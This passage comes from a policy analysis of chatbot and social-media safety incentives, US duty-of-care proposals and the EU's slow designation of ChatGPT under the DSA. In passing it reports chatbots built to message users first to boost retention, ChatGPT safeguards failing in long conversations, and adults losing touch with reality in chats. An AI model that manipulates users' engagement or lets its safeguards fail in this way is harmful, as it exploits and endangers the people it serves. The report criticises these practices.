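Many critics doubt that a company would keep such a rule, and internal evidence from Meta supports them. The New York Times described an experiment in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and showed the "bad" posts to fewer people. It worked, but people opened Facebook less often. Staff then tried a weaker version, which Facebook approved. It left more of the bad posts in people's feeds and did not reduce visits.

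The same incentives apply to chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents that describe Meta training its chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI in October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. He told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, that the new and safer model was not connecting with users, and that the goal was 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

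Others argue that early investment in safety now pays off, because lawsuits have become expensive and software has made review cheap. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to sweeping changes for minors on Instagram and Facebook. On 14 October, eight US states announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, and many of their claims resemble those against Meta. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five more complaints from private plaintiffs in the same period. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, which suggests that a lawsuit can speed up safety work even if it doesn't change the company's goals.

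The financial argument for hiring reviewers is strong. A team of 300 would cost $30 million a year under the earlier assumptions. That is worth paying if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss in court by three percentage points, even without counting harm to users.

The financial case for limiting growth is much weaker. Suppose a limit costs the company 5% of its 1.2 billion users, each worth $10 a year in revenue. The company loses $600 million, so the limit would have to lower the chance of the same loss by 60 percentage points to pay for itself. A company that considers only its own finances may therefore hire early, but it will probably keep growing even if it hires too late. Limits aimed at a few users, such as Microsoft's cap, are the exception because they cost so little.

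Lawsuits also come after the harm. Character.AI restricted minors a year after Garcia sued, and Meta reached its settlement almost 20 years after Facebook opened to anyone over 12. A company that goes bankrupt may not be able to pay its victims in full, and its product can stay in use after the company is gone. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology and is hiring much of the company's staff.

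For these reasons the group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for such harm and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires these tests. The group argues that voluntary promises are a poor substitute because companies can quietly drop them. It says that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

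The group believes such a law would probably have made OpenAI catch the weaknesses of ChatGPT for Teens before launch. But OpenAI had acknowledged a year earlier that its safeguards could fail in long conversations, so the more useful part of the law would be the requirement to fix known problems before launch. A duty that covered only minors would also not have helped Allan Brooks and the other adults who lost touch with reality while talking to ChatGPT.

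Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans, and that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with conflicting rules. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her warning applies more to bans like Character.AI's than to a duty of care, which lets the company choose its precautions. But under a duty of care, the company may not know whether its precautions were reasonable until a court decides years later.

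The critics seem to be right about when companies act, since a lawsuit, a regulator or a public scandal came first in nearly every case where a company restricted its product over safety. Legal pressure may have shortened the delay, from more than five years in Myanmar to one at Character.AI, though two cases this different can't establish a trend.

### How European oversight fell behind ChatGPT

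The EU already imposes something like a duty of care on the largest online services, but only after the European Commission designates them. A service qualifies for designation when it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table combines OpenAI's reported averages from Search Engine Land, PPC Land (2026) and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* with the October 2025 figure given earlier.

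| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

These figures are six-month averages and the number of users was growing fast, so ChatGPT search had almost certainly passed 45 million users by the end of March 2025. The first average above the threshold came out in October 2025, and Euronews reported on 22 October that the Commission had begun an assessment. According to Agence Europe, the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026. It designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, ten months after the assessment was announced.

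Part of the delay had a legal cause. The DSA predates ChatGPT and covers online platforms and search engines, so the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot was either. It concluded that the chatbot was a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web.

Reports differ on when the stricter duties begin. The Next Web and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) give the end of November, PPC Land the end of December, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026) the end of January 2027. The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), allows "four months, i.e. by January 2027". The law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, counts four months from the day the Commission notifies the company. If that was 31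 August, the duties start on 31 December, or a few days later if the notice took longer to arrive. The November date would allow only three months, and the late January date five.

The Commission lists the duties on its own page, European Commission's *DSA*. OpenAI will have to:

- identify and assess the risks its service poses to, among other things, fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and mental and physical wellbeing, as well as the risk of spreading illegal content
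- reduce those risks, for example by changing the design of the service or putting more resources into finding them
- set up an internal compliance function and undergo an independent audit at least once a year
- share data with the authorities and give approved researchers access to it
- publish a repository of its advertisements, and offer a version of any recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user

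Since the DSA sets no staffing level, OpenAI could comply with a small team if it persuaded the auditors and the Commission that its other measures were enough. Slaughter and May explain that OpenAI must assess the risks every year and also before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The second requirement is the closest the DSA comes to limiting growth. OpenAI changes its models constantly, so the difficulty will be deciding which changes require an assessment. The April 2025 update, for example, might have looked too minor.

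It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission counted users of the search function, and someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide may never trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagreed, many of the most dangerous conversations could fall outside the stricter rules.

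Penalties would take longer still. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the law sets no deadline for finishing a case. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. On the same schedule, a first fine for OpenAI would come in the summer of 2028, more than three years after ChatGPT search passed the threshold.
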